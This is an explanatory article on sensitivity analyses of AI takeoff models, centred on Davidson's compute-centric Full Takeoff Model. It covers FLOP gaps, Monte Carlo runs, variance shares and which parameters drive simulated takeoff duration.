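# What makes simulated AI takeoff fast or slow: sensitivity analyses of takeoff models

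## What takeoff models calculate and how their sensitivity is measured

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human intellectual work to doing all of it, or to surpassing people at it. Several groups have simulated this period since 2023. The modeller supplies assumptions, such as how fast spending on chips will grow and how much harder the last tasks are to automate than the first, and the program calculates how AI capability rises from year to year. One result is the takeoff duration, which is the simulated time between two stated levels of AI capability. A sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions account for the spread in such results.

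Results can vary widely even within a single model. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2023) reported 10,000 runs of one simulation. Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, the fastest tenth took 0.8 years or less to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The median was 2.9 years, and the slowest tenth took more than 12.5. Every run used the same equations, so the differences came from the inputs and depended on the ranges from which Davidson drew them.

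### Effective compute and the gap to cross

Most takeoff models measure AI progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as a multiplication. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the FLOP, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. Davidson measures effective compute in FLOP at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms, so one FLOP used with 2025 algorithms might count as ten. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) still estimates when coding will be fully automated from the effective compute required.

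Measuring AI progress in compute lets a model represent more spending, better chips and better algorithms on a single scale. This measure leaves out whatever can't be expressed as compute, and Davidson lists training data among the omissions.

Davidson then places tasks along the line according to the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform them. The artificial general intelligence (AGI) training requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks. The FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute this takes than training AI that can perform only 20% of the tasks. Davidson's best guesses are 10^36 FLOP for all tasks and 10^32 FLOP for 20% of them, a gap of four orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). He considers gaps from about 1 to about 8 OOMs plausible.

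What remains is to work out how fast developers cross the gap. In the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson writes the relation as

time to cross the gap = FLOP gap / growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run,

where the growth rate is the sum of three others: spending on training, FLOP per dollar, and software efficiency. His example has a gap of 6 OOMs and continuous growth rates of 30%, 40% and 40% a year. Together these make 110%, which multiplies effective compute about threefold each year. That is 0.48 OOMs a year, and 6 divided by 0.48 gives roughly 13 years.

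In a real takeoff, the speed would change over time. AI that can do part of the research raises the growth rate, which leads to more automation and raises the growth rate again. The Full Takeoff Model, the simulation used for the 10,000 runs, was built to calculate that feedback. Still, dividing the gap by the speed is a fair first description of what the model does.

### Where a takeoff starts and ends

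A duration means nothing until someone names its two ends, and modellers have named different ones.

Davidson's main measure of takeoff is the time between when AI could "readily automate" 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they prioritised it. "Automate" means that AI can perform the task and that there is enough computing power to run it in place of everyone now doing that task. Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A start at 5% might reflect a single success such as driving, while at 50% AI may already have transformed the economy. The same runs give a median of 2.9 years when he counts tasks across the whole economy and 4.3 years when he counts only tasks in software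 and hardware research.

Another measure in the longer report counts total cognitive output as the number of remote human workers who would add the same value. Takeoff begins when people and AI together produce twice what people would produce alone, and ends when they produce ten times what people would alone. This measure doesn't require choosing one capability to define "AGI", but like the share of automatable tasks, it is a quantity from a growth model and is hard to observe.

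World economic growth is much easier to observe, and Davidson also reports the time it takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. (The recent rate is about 3%.) This measures AI's impact rather than its capabilities, and the two can change at different speeds. In his model, a shortage of machines and buildings limits output however much thinking AI does, so going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might not even double world output. Regulation could delay the impact further. But very capable AI might remove these delays, and growth would then rise faster than capability did.

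The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures takeoff from a later starting point than Davidson's model. It starts at the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI developer, and ends at artificial superintelligence, an AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. A two-year takeoff on this measure is a different forecast from a two-year takeoff on Davidson's, because much of his 20-to-100% period may be over before the Automated Coder arrives, and superintelligence lies beyond his endpoint.

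### Duration and date

How long takeoff lasts is different from when AGI arrives, though people confuse the two, and the same change to an input can push them in opposite directions. In Davidson's model, widening the FLOP gap while keeping the AGI training requirement fixed makes takeoff slower but AGI earlier. AI that can do 20% of tasks then needs less compute, so it appears sooner. Takeoff lasts longer because training compute has to grow more between that point and AGI, but AGI still arrives earlier because AI starts helping with research sooner.

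For this reason, a ranking of inputs for one output does not apply to the other. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analyses the sensitivity of the year in which AI automates 99% of AI research and development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027. Both outputs are dates, not takeoff durations, although a modeller may link the two. In the AI Futures Model, runs with early dates also tend to have fast takeoffs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its makers, doubts that link and suspects that a late takeoff might be extremely fast, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then.

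### Three ways to find the inputs that matter

A toy model is enough to compare the methods. In it, takeoff time is the gap divided by the speed. The gap lies between 1 and 8 OOMs and the speed between 0.3 and 1 OOM a year. The two are independent and log-uniform, meaning that equal ratios are equally likely. For example, the gap is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 OOMs as between 4 and 8. The median gap is 2.8 OOMs and the median speed is 0.55 OOMs a year, which give a takeoff time of 5.2 years.

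**One-at-a-time analysis** moves one input from its low to its high value while the others stay fixed. Raising the gap increases the answer from 1.8 to 14.6 years, an eightfold change. Raising the speed reduces it from 9.4 to 2.8 years, a little over threefold, so the gap has the larger effect.

But the slowest takeoff these assumptions allow is 8 / 0.3, or almost 27 years, and the exercise never tests it because that would require setting both inputs to their extremes at once. The share of combinations left untested grows with the number of inputs. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) calculates that with ten inputs, varying one at a time leaves more than 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. The method also misses interactions, where changing two inputs together has a different effect from the sum of the separate changes.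 Davidson's ranking of parameters uses this method, and *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, by Epoch AI, the research organisation that coded his model, calls the analysis "superficial".

**Monte Carlo analysis** runs the model thousands of times, drawing every input at random from its range. For the toy model, it gives a 10th percentile of 2.0 years, a median of 5.2 and a 90th percentile of 13.1. Extreme combinations of inputs are weighted by how likely they are. The spread of results measures how uncertain the answer is, which Saltelli and colleagues distinguish from identifying which input causes the uncertainty. To show the effect of one parameter, METR holds it at a series of values, draws the rest at random each time, and plots the median.

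The draws have to reflect correlations between inputs. If AGI needs little compute, the FLOP gap must be small, and Davidson also expects investment to grow faster from the lower base. Small gaps therefore tend to come with high speeds, which makes very fast and very slow takeoffs more likely. In the toy model, a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of gap and speed raises the variance of log time by about 43%. Davidson built such correlations into his runs, but he thinks he made them too strong, which would exaggerate both tails.

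**Variance-based analysis** divides the spread of the output among the inputs and their interactions. The first-order share of an input X in the variance of a result T is

S = Var(E[T | X]) / Var(T).

An input X's own share of the variance in T measures how much the average of T, taken over all the other inputs, varies as X changes. Its total share adds every interaction in which it takes part, though *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) warns that the total doesn't show which interactions those are. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) estimates that getting one input's share to within 10% takes around 10,000 model runs, and at that rate a model with thirty inputs would need 300,000. Dividing the variance cleanly also depends on the inputs being independent. When two inputs are correlated, part of the variance belongs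 to the pair, and *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) points out that much of the statistical theory no longer applies.

All three methods can mislead when a model has a threshold. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes a year and each later doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take 26 years. If each takes 0.7 times as long, ten doublings take 3.2 years, and the total stays below 3.4 years however many more follow. The total time has a limit only when the ratio is below 1, so a modeller who tests only values above 1 will miss this behaviour. If the tested range includes values on both sides of 1, a single variance share hides the difference between the two outcomes. The AI Futures Project's central estimate for one version of the ratio is 1.2, but 38% of its simulations fall below 1.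 Models of self-improving software have a similar threshold in the returns to software research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

### Why compare durations on a log scale

Takeoff durations have a long tail on the slow side. Davidson's 10th percentile is 2.1 years below his median, while his 90th percentile is 9.6 years above it. As ratios, the two distances are nearly equal, since the median is 3.6 times the 10th percentile and the 90th percentile is 4.3 times the median. Multiplying and dividing uncertain quantities tends to produce this pattern.

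If takeoff time is measured in years, the few very long runs dominate its variance. In the toy model, the gap then accounts for 68% of the variance, the speed for 24%, and an interaction between them for 8%. Taking logarithms turns gap divided by speed into a subtraction, log time = log gap − log speed, so the interaction vanishes and the shares become 75% for the gap and 25% for the speed. But the log scale treats the difference between one month and two as equal to the difference between ten years and twenty, which may be the wrong weighting for someone who has to prepare within a given number of years.

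### How the range makes the ranking

The 75% is the gap's share of the combined variance of the gap and the speed, measured on a base-10 log scale. A quantity spread evenly over an interval of width w has variance w²/12. The gap's interval has width log(8/1) = 0.903, which gives a variance of 0.068. The speed's interval has width log(1/0.3) = 0.523, which gives a variance of 0.023. The gap's share is therefore 0.068/(0.068 + 0.023), or 75%. This result depends only on the ratio between the top and bottom of each range.

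Davidson's own remarks could support a narrower range for the gap, between 2 and 6 OOMs. A gap below about 2 seems to him inconsistent with how AI abilities have grown with scale, and one much above 5 fits poorly with how intelligence varies with brain size. Narrowing the range reduces its width to log(6/2) = 0.477 and the variance to 0.019. The gap's share drops to 45%, and speed becomes the more important input. Alternatively, one could keep the wide gap and narrow the speed to between 0.4 and 0.7 OOMs a year, the late and early speeds in Davidson's rough calculation without AI automation.

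| Gap (OOMs) | Speed (OOMs a year) | 10th percentile (years) | Median (years) | 90th percentile (years) | Gap's share of variance in log time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0.3 to 1 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 75% |
| 2 to 6 | 0.3 to 1 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 12.0 | 45% |
| 1 to 8 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 12.3 | 93% |

Every row uses the same model, in which doubling the gap doubles the time and doubling the speed halves it. Yet the gap's share ranges from under half to nearly all, while the median changes by about a year. A parameter's importance therefore depends on the range the modeller assigned to it. A parameter can rank first because it has a strong effect or merely because the modeller knew little about it.

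If the ranges are honest, a wide range marks where better evidence would narrow the forecast most. But ranges are judgements, and Saltelli and colleagues note that modellers can be tempted to adjust them until the output looks presentable. Hart and Gremaud suggest a check that needs no new simulations. They reweight the existing runs as if the inputs had come from somewhat different distributions, and look for the reweighting that changes the shares most. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) proposes starting with wide intervals, putting more probability near the best guess, and only then testing whether the shares hold up when the distributions change. This order makes sense because reweighting cannot reach values that nobody sampled.

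## 2023: the Full Takeoff Model and the width of its results

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from June 2023, was the first simulation of AI takeoff to come with a full probability distribution of durations. Epoch AI coded the model, ran the simulations, and built a website where anyone can change the inputs. The simulations start from AI as it stood in 2022, when the largest publicly known training run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so their numbers are now out of date. The way the model turns uncertain inputs into a spread of durations is still worth studying in detail.

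*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes the model as building on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report and on economic growth models in which machines gradually take over tasks from people. Cotra's report estimates the compute needed for transformative AI by analogy with brains and evolution, then estimates when a training run will be that large. Her framework has one threshold, so it gives a date. Davidson added a lower threshold, for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and an economy that changes as AI advances from the lower threshold to the higher one.

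### One time step

Each step starts with the largest training run. The program calculates the run's effective compute from its budget, FLOP per dollar and software efficiency, then uses that to determine the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform.

The program then checks whether there is enough compute to run AI in place of all the people doing those tasks. This requirement rarely limits automation, because on the best-guess inputs the world has enough compute to run about ten trillion copies of AGI by the time someone trains it. It can limit automation if AGI needs very little training compute, because AGI then arrives while chips are still scarce.

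The model has three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines labour, capital, AI and the current level of automation, and in each the tasks that AI can't yet do limit how much the other tasks can add to output. Capital means machines and buildings in the first two functions, but in software research compute for experiments takes its place.

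The model then converts research into progress at rates that Davidson fitted to historical data. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative spending on software research brings about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If cumulative software research grows at 25% a year, efficiency grows at about 31% and doubles every 2.2 years. If help from AI raised research growth to 50%, efficiency growth would rise to about 62%. Human and AI contributions multiply, so if extra hiring doubles the research input and automation doubles it again, the total is four times as large.

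The training budget also grows, both because developers spend a larger share of world output on the largest run and because world output grows. If AI lifts economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, the budget grows 4 percentage points faster.

The model has one abrupt change, which comes when AI can automate 6% of tasks and investors "wake up" to its value. Annual growth in labour and capital for hardware research then jumps from about 4% to 17%, and growth in labour for software research rises from about 20% to 25%. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run also starts to rise rapidly, until it reaches a cap. Davidson calls his investment assumptions "hacky" because the model doesn't represent why anyone invests.

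At each step, the program updates its stocks of capital, labour and compute, which then feed into the next step. This feedback is weak at first and then very strong. In the median results, software efficiency doubles every 2.9 years when full automation is ten years away, and every 2.4 years when it is five years away. With two years to go the doubling time is 1.2 years, and with one year to go it is 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. FLOP per dollar follows nearly the same path. The doubling time of world output falls from 21 years to 0.7 years over the same decade. Davidson thinks this is too fast, because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it.

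### How the runs drew their inputs

For each input, Davidson chose a conservative value, which makes takeoff slower, a best guess, and an aggressive value, which makes it faster. The program drew each input log-uniformly from between the conservative value and the best guess with probability one half, and otherwise log-uniformly from between the best guess and the aggressive value.

If an input has a low value of 1, a best guess of 4 and a high value of 8, half the draws fall between 1 and 4, a factor of four, and half between 4 and 8, a factor of two. On a log scale, the draws are twice as dense just above the best guess as just below it. The best guess is always the median draw, and no draw lies below 1 or above 8. These hard limits thin the tails of the results, which works against the effect of the overly strong correlations between inputs. Davidson doesn't say which effect is larger.

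The strongest correlation is between the growth of investment in different areas. If investment in software research grows quickly in a given run, investment in chips and training usually does too. The speed of takeoff is a sum of several growth rates, and if these varied independently, a slow one would often offset a fast one. Correlating them makes both very high and very low speeds more common. A weaker correlation links the AGI training requirement to the FLOP gap. AGI might need "long-horizon" training, in which a model has to run for months for each data point it learns from. Training AGI would then take a lot of compute, while AI might still learn many ordinary tasks with much less.

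The AGI training requirement has its own distribution, which Davidson adapted from Cotra's report. He raised it by one order of magnitude because AGI is a higher bar than the "transformative AI" that Cotra forecast. He also lowered the probability that AGI needs more compute than evolution used, from 10% to 4%. The median is about 10^36 FLOP.

Some draws contradicted what was known about AI in 2023. For example, if a draw put the AGI training requirement at 10^30 FLOP and the gap at 7 orders of magnitude, AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks would need only 10^23 FLOP, which developers had already passed. The program rejected any draw that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development (R&D). It then kept the AGI training requirement and redrew the other inputs. Cotra had already adjusted her distribution because transformative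 AI did not seem close, so redrawing the requirement would have counted the same evidence twice.

This resampling lowers the median FLOP gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3 because it mostly removes wide gaps when AGI requirements are low. If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP, even a gap of 8 OOMs puts the 20% threshold at 10^28, well beyond the largest run of 2022, so wide gaps remain possible. If AGI needs 10^30, any gap above about 5.5 OOMs puts that threshold below the size of a run that had already happened. The actual limit is stricter, since the test uses 1% of the economy rather than 20%. Davidson's direct estimates of the gap are also smaller when AGI needs less compute. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, his best guess is 2 to 3 OOMs if AGI needs 10^30 FLOP, and 5 to 6 if it needs 10^38 or more.

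### From eight years to three

The median of about 3 years is the last of five estimates, and Davidson reports how he got from each to the next.

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Gap divided by speed, with human investment only | 8 |
| Full model with AI automation left out | 12 |
| Full model with AI automation, best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Median over many runs, with a median gap of 3.3 OOMs | 4 |
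| The same, allowing for R&D to be easier to automate than other work | 3 |

The 8-year figure comes from a toy calculation in which AI doesn't help with research. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the training budget grows at 97% a year just after the wake-up. Hardware improves at about 25% and software at 31%, for a total of 153%, or 0.66 OOMs a year. Once the largest run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips, budget growth drops to 22% and the total falls to 78%, or 0.34 OOMs a year. These rates are close to the 0.7 and 0.4 that Davidson uses. At an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, crossing a gap of 4 OOMs takes 8 years. It would take 11 to 15 years at the growth rates in Cotra's report, which has no wake-up.

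The full model, still without AI automation, lengthens this to 12 years. It includes obstacles that the toy calculation ignores, such as the wait before factories can produce newly designed chips and the parallelisation penalty, which is the loss from having more researchers work at once.

AI automation then makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose the share of tasks that AI performs rises evenly from 20% to 100% across the gap, and people move to whatever tasks remain. When half the tasks are automated, each remaining task has twice as many people working on it, and progress is twice as fast. The time needed for each OOM is therefore proportional to the share of tasks left to people. That share falls from 80% to zero and averages 40%, and 40% of 12 years is 4.8 years. The match with the simulation is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out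 the large number of AI copies, which speeds takeoff up further, and diminishing returns to research, which slow it down.

Resampling accounts for nearly all of the drop from 5 years to 4, since 5 × 3.3/4 is 4.1. The last year of the reduction comes from allowing for AI to automate R&D earlier than the rest of the economy. When AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it may be doing 40% of those in R&D, so progress is already faster at the start of the measured takeoff period.

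The steps multiply the duration by 1.5, 0.42, 0.8 and 0.75. AI automation has the largest effect. The last two steps together shorten the estimate by 40%, but neither rests on new evidence that takeoff will be fast. One removes combinations of inputs that didn't fit the world of 2023, and the other treats a single input as uncertain. In this Monte Carlo analysis, uncertainty about inputs shifted the centre of the distribution as well as widening it.

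The medians also differ between versions of the work. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median duration of 3.6 years and a median AGI date of 2045, while Davidson's report gives 2.9 years and 2043. The first pair of figures presumably comes from an earlier set of runs.

### The width of the distribution

The table below shows the number of years from 20% to 100% automation of the tasks. The first two columns of results come from the main 10,000 runs. The third comes from a second set of runs, in which Davidson lowered the median AGI training requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP because some people found his figure too high. The last column gives his own beliefs after allowing for what the model leaves out.

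| Percentile | Main runs, whole economy | Main runs, R&D tasks only | Lower AGI requirement, whole economy | Davidson's beliefs, whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | – |
| 3rd | – | – | – | 0.1 |
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 | 20 |
| 99th | 28 | 30.7 | 20 | – |

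The simulated percentiles include only runs that reached full automation by 2100, so they leave out some slow takeoffs. For example, the table would exclude a run that took 35 years, reaching 20% automation in 2070 and 100% in 2105. About 11% of the main runs had not reached full automation by 2100. If all of them would have had takeoffs longer than 12.5 years, then 12.5 years would be the 80th percentile of all runs rather than the 90th, and the median would rise only to about three and a half years. The cut-off therefore affects the median fairly little, but the reported upper percentiles are lower bounds.

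In the main runs, the 90th percentile for takeoff duration is about 16 times the 10th. Much of that spread arises because longer distances tend to be paired with slower speeds. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the same framework, gives the distance and speed for three cases. The median case covers 3.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) at 1.3 OOMs a year, which takes about 3 years. The aggressive case covers 1 OOM at 2 a year, which takes half a year, and the conservative case covers 8 OOMs at 0.5 a year, which takes 16 years. The conservative case has eight times the distance of the aggressive case and a quarter of the speed, so it takes 32 times as long.

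Takeoff takes less than a year in about 15% of the main runs. Most of these runs combine a small gap with plenty of room to move existing chips into the largest training run, so a developer can cross most of the gap by spending more, without waiting for better chips or algorithms. In some of these runs, AI has also automated much of R&D before the measured takeoff begins.

That early automation explains why takeoff is slower when measured on R&D tasks. If R&D is much easier to automate than other work, AI reaches 20% of R&D tasks long before it reaches 20% of all tasks, so the R&D measurement starts sooner and includes some of the slow early years.

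Lowering the AGI training requirement by 5 OOMs cuts the median takeoff time for the whole economy from 2.9 years to 1.7. For R&D tasks it cuts the median much less, from 4.3 years to 3.7, and the 10th percentile even rises slightly, from 1.6 years to 1.7. Whether easier AGI means faster takeoff therefore depends a good deal on which tasks one counts. The lower requirement has a larger effect on dates, moving the median year of full automation from 2043 to 2034.

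The choice of measure matters less in the main runs. The time for AI to go from doubling total cognitive output to multiplying it by ten has a median of 2.1 years, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.7 and 8.6 years. The time for world economic growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year has a median of 2.4 years, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.7 and 12.2 years. By either measure, the slowest tenth of takeoffs last more than ten times as long as the fastest tenth.

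### Why Davidson's own range is wider

Davidson's own distribution is wider than the simulated one. Its 90th percentile is 67 times its 10th, compared with 16 times in the main runs, but the two medians are nearly the same.

He made two adjustments by judgment. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI capabilities might jump. In the model they rise smoothly with effective compute, so takeoff can be very fast only if the gap is small or AI crosses it quickly. A jump could take AI across even a wide gap at once. He finds the specific arguments for such jumps unconvincing and puts the chance of a substantial one around the human range at about 6%.

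The other adjustment lengthens takeoff by about 30%, because developers need time to gather data and put AI to work in their own research, and people whose tasks AI has taken over need time to move to new ones. This turns the simulated 80th percentile of 7.6 years into 9.9, which matches his figure of 10. The 90th percentile of 12.5 years becomes 16, but his figure is 20, so he lengthened the slow tail by more than 30%. His range covers ordinary testing and gradual release, but not an unusually large effort to slow down out of fear of catastrophe.

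Some historical evidence supports the slow tail. Davidson cites a finding by the research group AI Impacts that AI took decades to cross the range of human ability in chess, Go and checkers, and he counts it as a reason to doubt any framework in which AI crosses the human range on most valuable tasks in under ten years. Progress in those games may have been slow because investment grew slowly and AI wasn't helping with the research. Alternatively, the FLOP gap may be at the high end of his range, which would mean that AGI is harder to train than he thinks.

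### Uncertainty about the equations

Changing the input ranges cannot show how wrong the equations might be. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The reviewer still thought the project was close to the best this kind of analysis can do, but gave an example of how much a single equation can matter.

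In Davidson's model, an algorithm that doubles efficiency doubles effective compute for a training run of any size. But measurements on two types of neural network, LSTMs and the transformers that largely replaced them in language modelling, show that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. An LSTM's error above a common floor is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.167, and a transformer's to compute raised to the power 0.197. The ratio of the exponents is 1.18, so between runs of 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP the advantage grows by a factor of (10^12)^0.18, or about 150. Three more advances of that kind before AGI would together be worth several million times the compute, which is more than 6 OOMs, while the best-guess gap is only 4. Nobody knows whether future advances will scale like this one, but the simulated distribution gives the possibility no weight.

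The reviewer also thought the gap itself might be too small. Davidson had averaged several kinds of evidence, including the roughly 5 OOMs suggested by the progress of language models and the 2 to 3 suggested by how IQ varies with brain size. But people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, while an AI can be excellent at one and useless at another. Comparing brains therefore gives only a lower limit on how far apart the easiest and hardest tasks are for AI. If several of the figures are lower limits, the estimate should be no lower than the largest of them, and averaging in the smaller ones wrongly pulls it down. This objection seems right about the brain comparisons. It doesn't settle how wide the gap is, because Davidson also argues for a narrower one on the grounds that businesses may find it so awkward to automate half a job that partial automation arrives only shortly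 before full automation.

The reviewer also criticized the very fast growth at the end of each run, pointing out that progress can speed up without limit only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero. When software efficiency doubles every ten weeks, a delay of even three months before new AI is used for research would slow the next doubling considerably. The reviewer expected either a much faster takeoff than the model gives, because of some new algorithmic trick, or a slower one if the model is roughly right. This spread is wider than the model's in both directions, much like Davidson's own.

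The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it would have predicted the following decade. Later data showed that AI inputs were growing about five times as fast as Davidson had assumed, and that AI could already do roughly 1 to 10% of AI research tasks, which suggests a lower AGI training requirement. When rerun with both changes, the model predicts full automation of the economy by about 2030. Part of the 1 to 10% range is above the 5% ceiling for R&D in the 2023 resampling, so some draws that the program rejected as impossible would now be allowed.

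## 2023: which parameters mattered most in the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson ranked seven parameters by their importance for takeoff speed, varying one at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value. His summary gives the ranking but not the size of each effect.

The table below shows his ranking, along with values and effects from other calculations with the same model. Several of these effects are changes in the date of full automation rather than the length of takeoff, so they show how strongly a parameter acts but can't confirm its rank.

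| Rank | Parameter | Best guess | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AGI training requirement | 10^36 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP | Median takeoff falls from 2.9 to 1.7 years |
| 2 | FLOP gap | 4 OOMs (range 1 to 8) | 2 OOMs | Takeoff without AI automation falls from 8 years to 2 or 3 |
| 3 | Parallelisation penalty | Exponent of 0.7 | 0.1 | Full automation comes 5 years later |
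| 4 | Returns to software research | 1.25 | Higher, to match faster past progress | AGI comes 2 to 5 years earlier |
| 5 | How much easier AI research is to automate than the wider economy | For example, 40% of research tasks when AI can do 20% of all tasks | Equally hard | Median takeoff rises from about 3 to 4 years |
| 6 | Bottleneck from unautomated tasks (ρ) | −0.5 | −1.25 | The largest possible boost from automating half the tasks falls from 8 times to 3.5 times |
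| 7 | Trade between training and running compute | Training run 1 to 3 OOMs smaller | No trade | Full automation comes about 5 years later |

### How each parameter acts

A wider FLOP gap lengthens takeoff directly, while the AGI training requirement affects how quickly developers cross the gap. If AGI needs little compute, the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so a developer can cross part of the gap quickly by using a larger share. If the requirement is high, developers have already made most of that increase and must wait for more chips and better algorithms.

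The parallelisation penalty is an exponent on research effort. At 0.7, ten times the effort produces five times the progress. AI speeds up takeoff by multiplying research effort, so the exponent determines how much of the extra effort turns into progress. Some critics wanted a much stronger penalty because they expected many companies and governments to chase the same lucrative technology and duplicate each other's work. At 0.1, ten times the effort produces only 1.3 times the progress. But the model also applies the exponent when AI makes each existing researcher twice as fast. This adds no researchers, so a penalty based on hiring more people may be too strong.

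The best guess of 1.25 for returns to software research depends on Davidson's assumption that software for training AGI doubles in efficiency every 2.5 years. Most measurements in particular fields of AI gave a doubling time of one to two years. He fitted the returns to past progress, so a doubling time of 1.25 years would have given returns of 2.5.

If AI research is easier to automate than other work, its automation starts earlier. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page on the model's website, gives a median date of 2036.7 for automating 20% of research tasks and 2038.3 for automating 20% of tasks in the whole economy.

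The bottleneck parameter, ρ, describes how much the tasks that people still do hold back the rest. If AI does a share x of the tasks, it multiplies output by somewhere between

1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ).

With half the tasks automated and ρ at −0.5, the boost is between 2 and 8 times. The lower figure assumes that people move to the remaining tasks and AI only matches what they used to produce on the automated ones. The upper figure assumes unlimited AI on the automated tasks. With three quarters of the tasks automated, the boost is between 4 and 64 times, but the upper figure falls to 12 if ρ is −1.25.

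Without AI automation, takeoff would last 8 years. If AI took over tasks at an even rate across the gap, with unlimited AI and no diminishing returns to research, takeoff would shrink to about 1.0 year with ρ at −0.5 and about 1.9 years with ρ at −1.25.

The last parameter reflects how AI often does better when it thinks for longer. Davidson cites an OpenAI result on maths problems in which generating 100 solutions and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Suppose AGI needs a training run of 10^36 FLOP and a developer has managed only 10^34. If the world has enough chips to run 100 billion AGIs, the developer could give the weaker AI more time to think and perhaps get the output of a billion AGIs. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer thought the case for including this trade between thinking time and training compute was strong, and estimated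 that extra thinking time could replace at most about 3 orders of magnitude of training compute.

### Why the first two parameters are hard to separate

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the same model, Davidson interpolates between the compute needed for AI to do 20% of tasks and the compute needed for all of them. The model's code also extends the curve below 20%. If the gap between the 20% and 100% requirements is G orders of magnitude (OOMs), AI that can do half the tasks needs 0.57G OOMs less compute than AGI. The reduction is 1.21G OOMs for 10% of tasks and 1.36G for 5%, and the curve reaches 0% of tasks at 1.5G.

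This curve limits how wide the gap can be. It puts the 1% level below AGI by about 1.47 times the gap, measured in OOMs, and the Monte Carlo runs rejected any draw in which the largest training run of 2022 was above that level. That run was 11.5 OOMs short of 10^36 FLOP. If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP, the gap can't exceed 11.5/1.47, or 7.8 OOMs, which is close to the limit of 7.5 he gives. If AGI needs 10^30 FLOP, the limit is 3.8 OOMs.

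If the requirement is 10^30, even the best-guess gap of 4 OOMs is too wide, because it would mean that AI in 2022 could already do about 4% of cognitive tasks. A modeller can easily produce this combination by lowering the requirement and leaving everything else unchanged.

The ranking is even less clear because the two inputs are correlated. Low requirements usually come with narrower gaps, so whether the requirement or the gap ranks first depends partly on how much of their shared effect is attributed to each.

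### Where the range of 1 to 8 OOMs comes from

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calls the gap "very important but very uncertain", second only to the AGI training requirement. He scored each kind of evidence from 1 to 5 by how much weight he gave it.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests (OOMs) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in training compute between domains | More than 3, best guess 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
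| Progress with scale within one domain | More than 4, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Brain size and IQ in people | Best guess 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | Best guess 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Length of the tasks used in training | More than 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The evidence on different domains starts with Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of GPT language models' scores on a set of benchmarks. He forecast that the models would pass 90% on the first benchmark with 4 to 5 OOMs less compute than on the last. Davidson reduced this gap to 3 OOMs because newer training methods make scores rise faster with compute, then added 2 OOMs because paid work is more varied than benchmarks.

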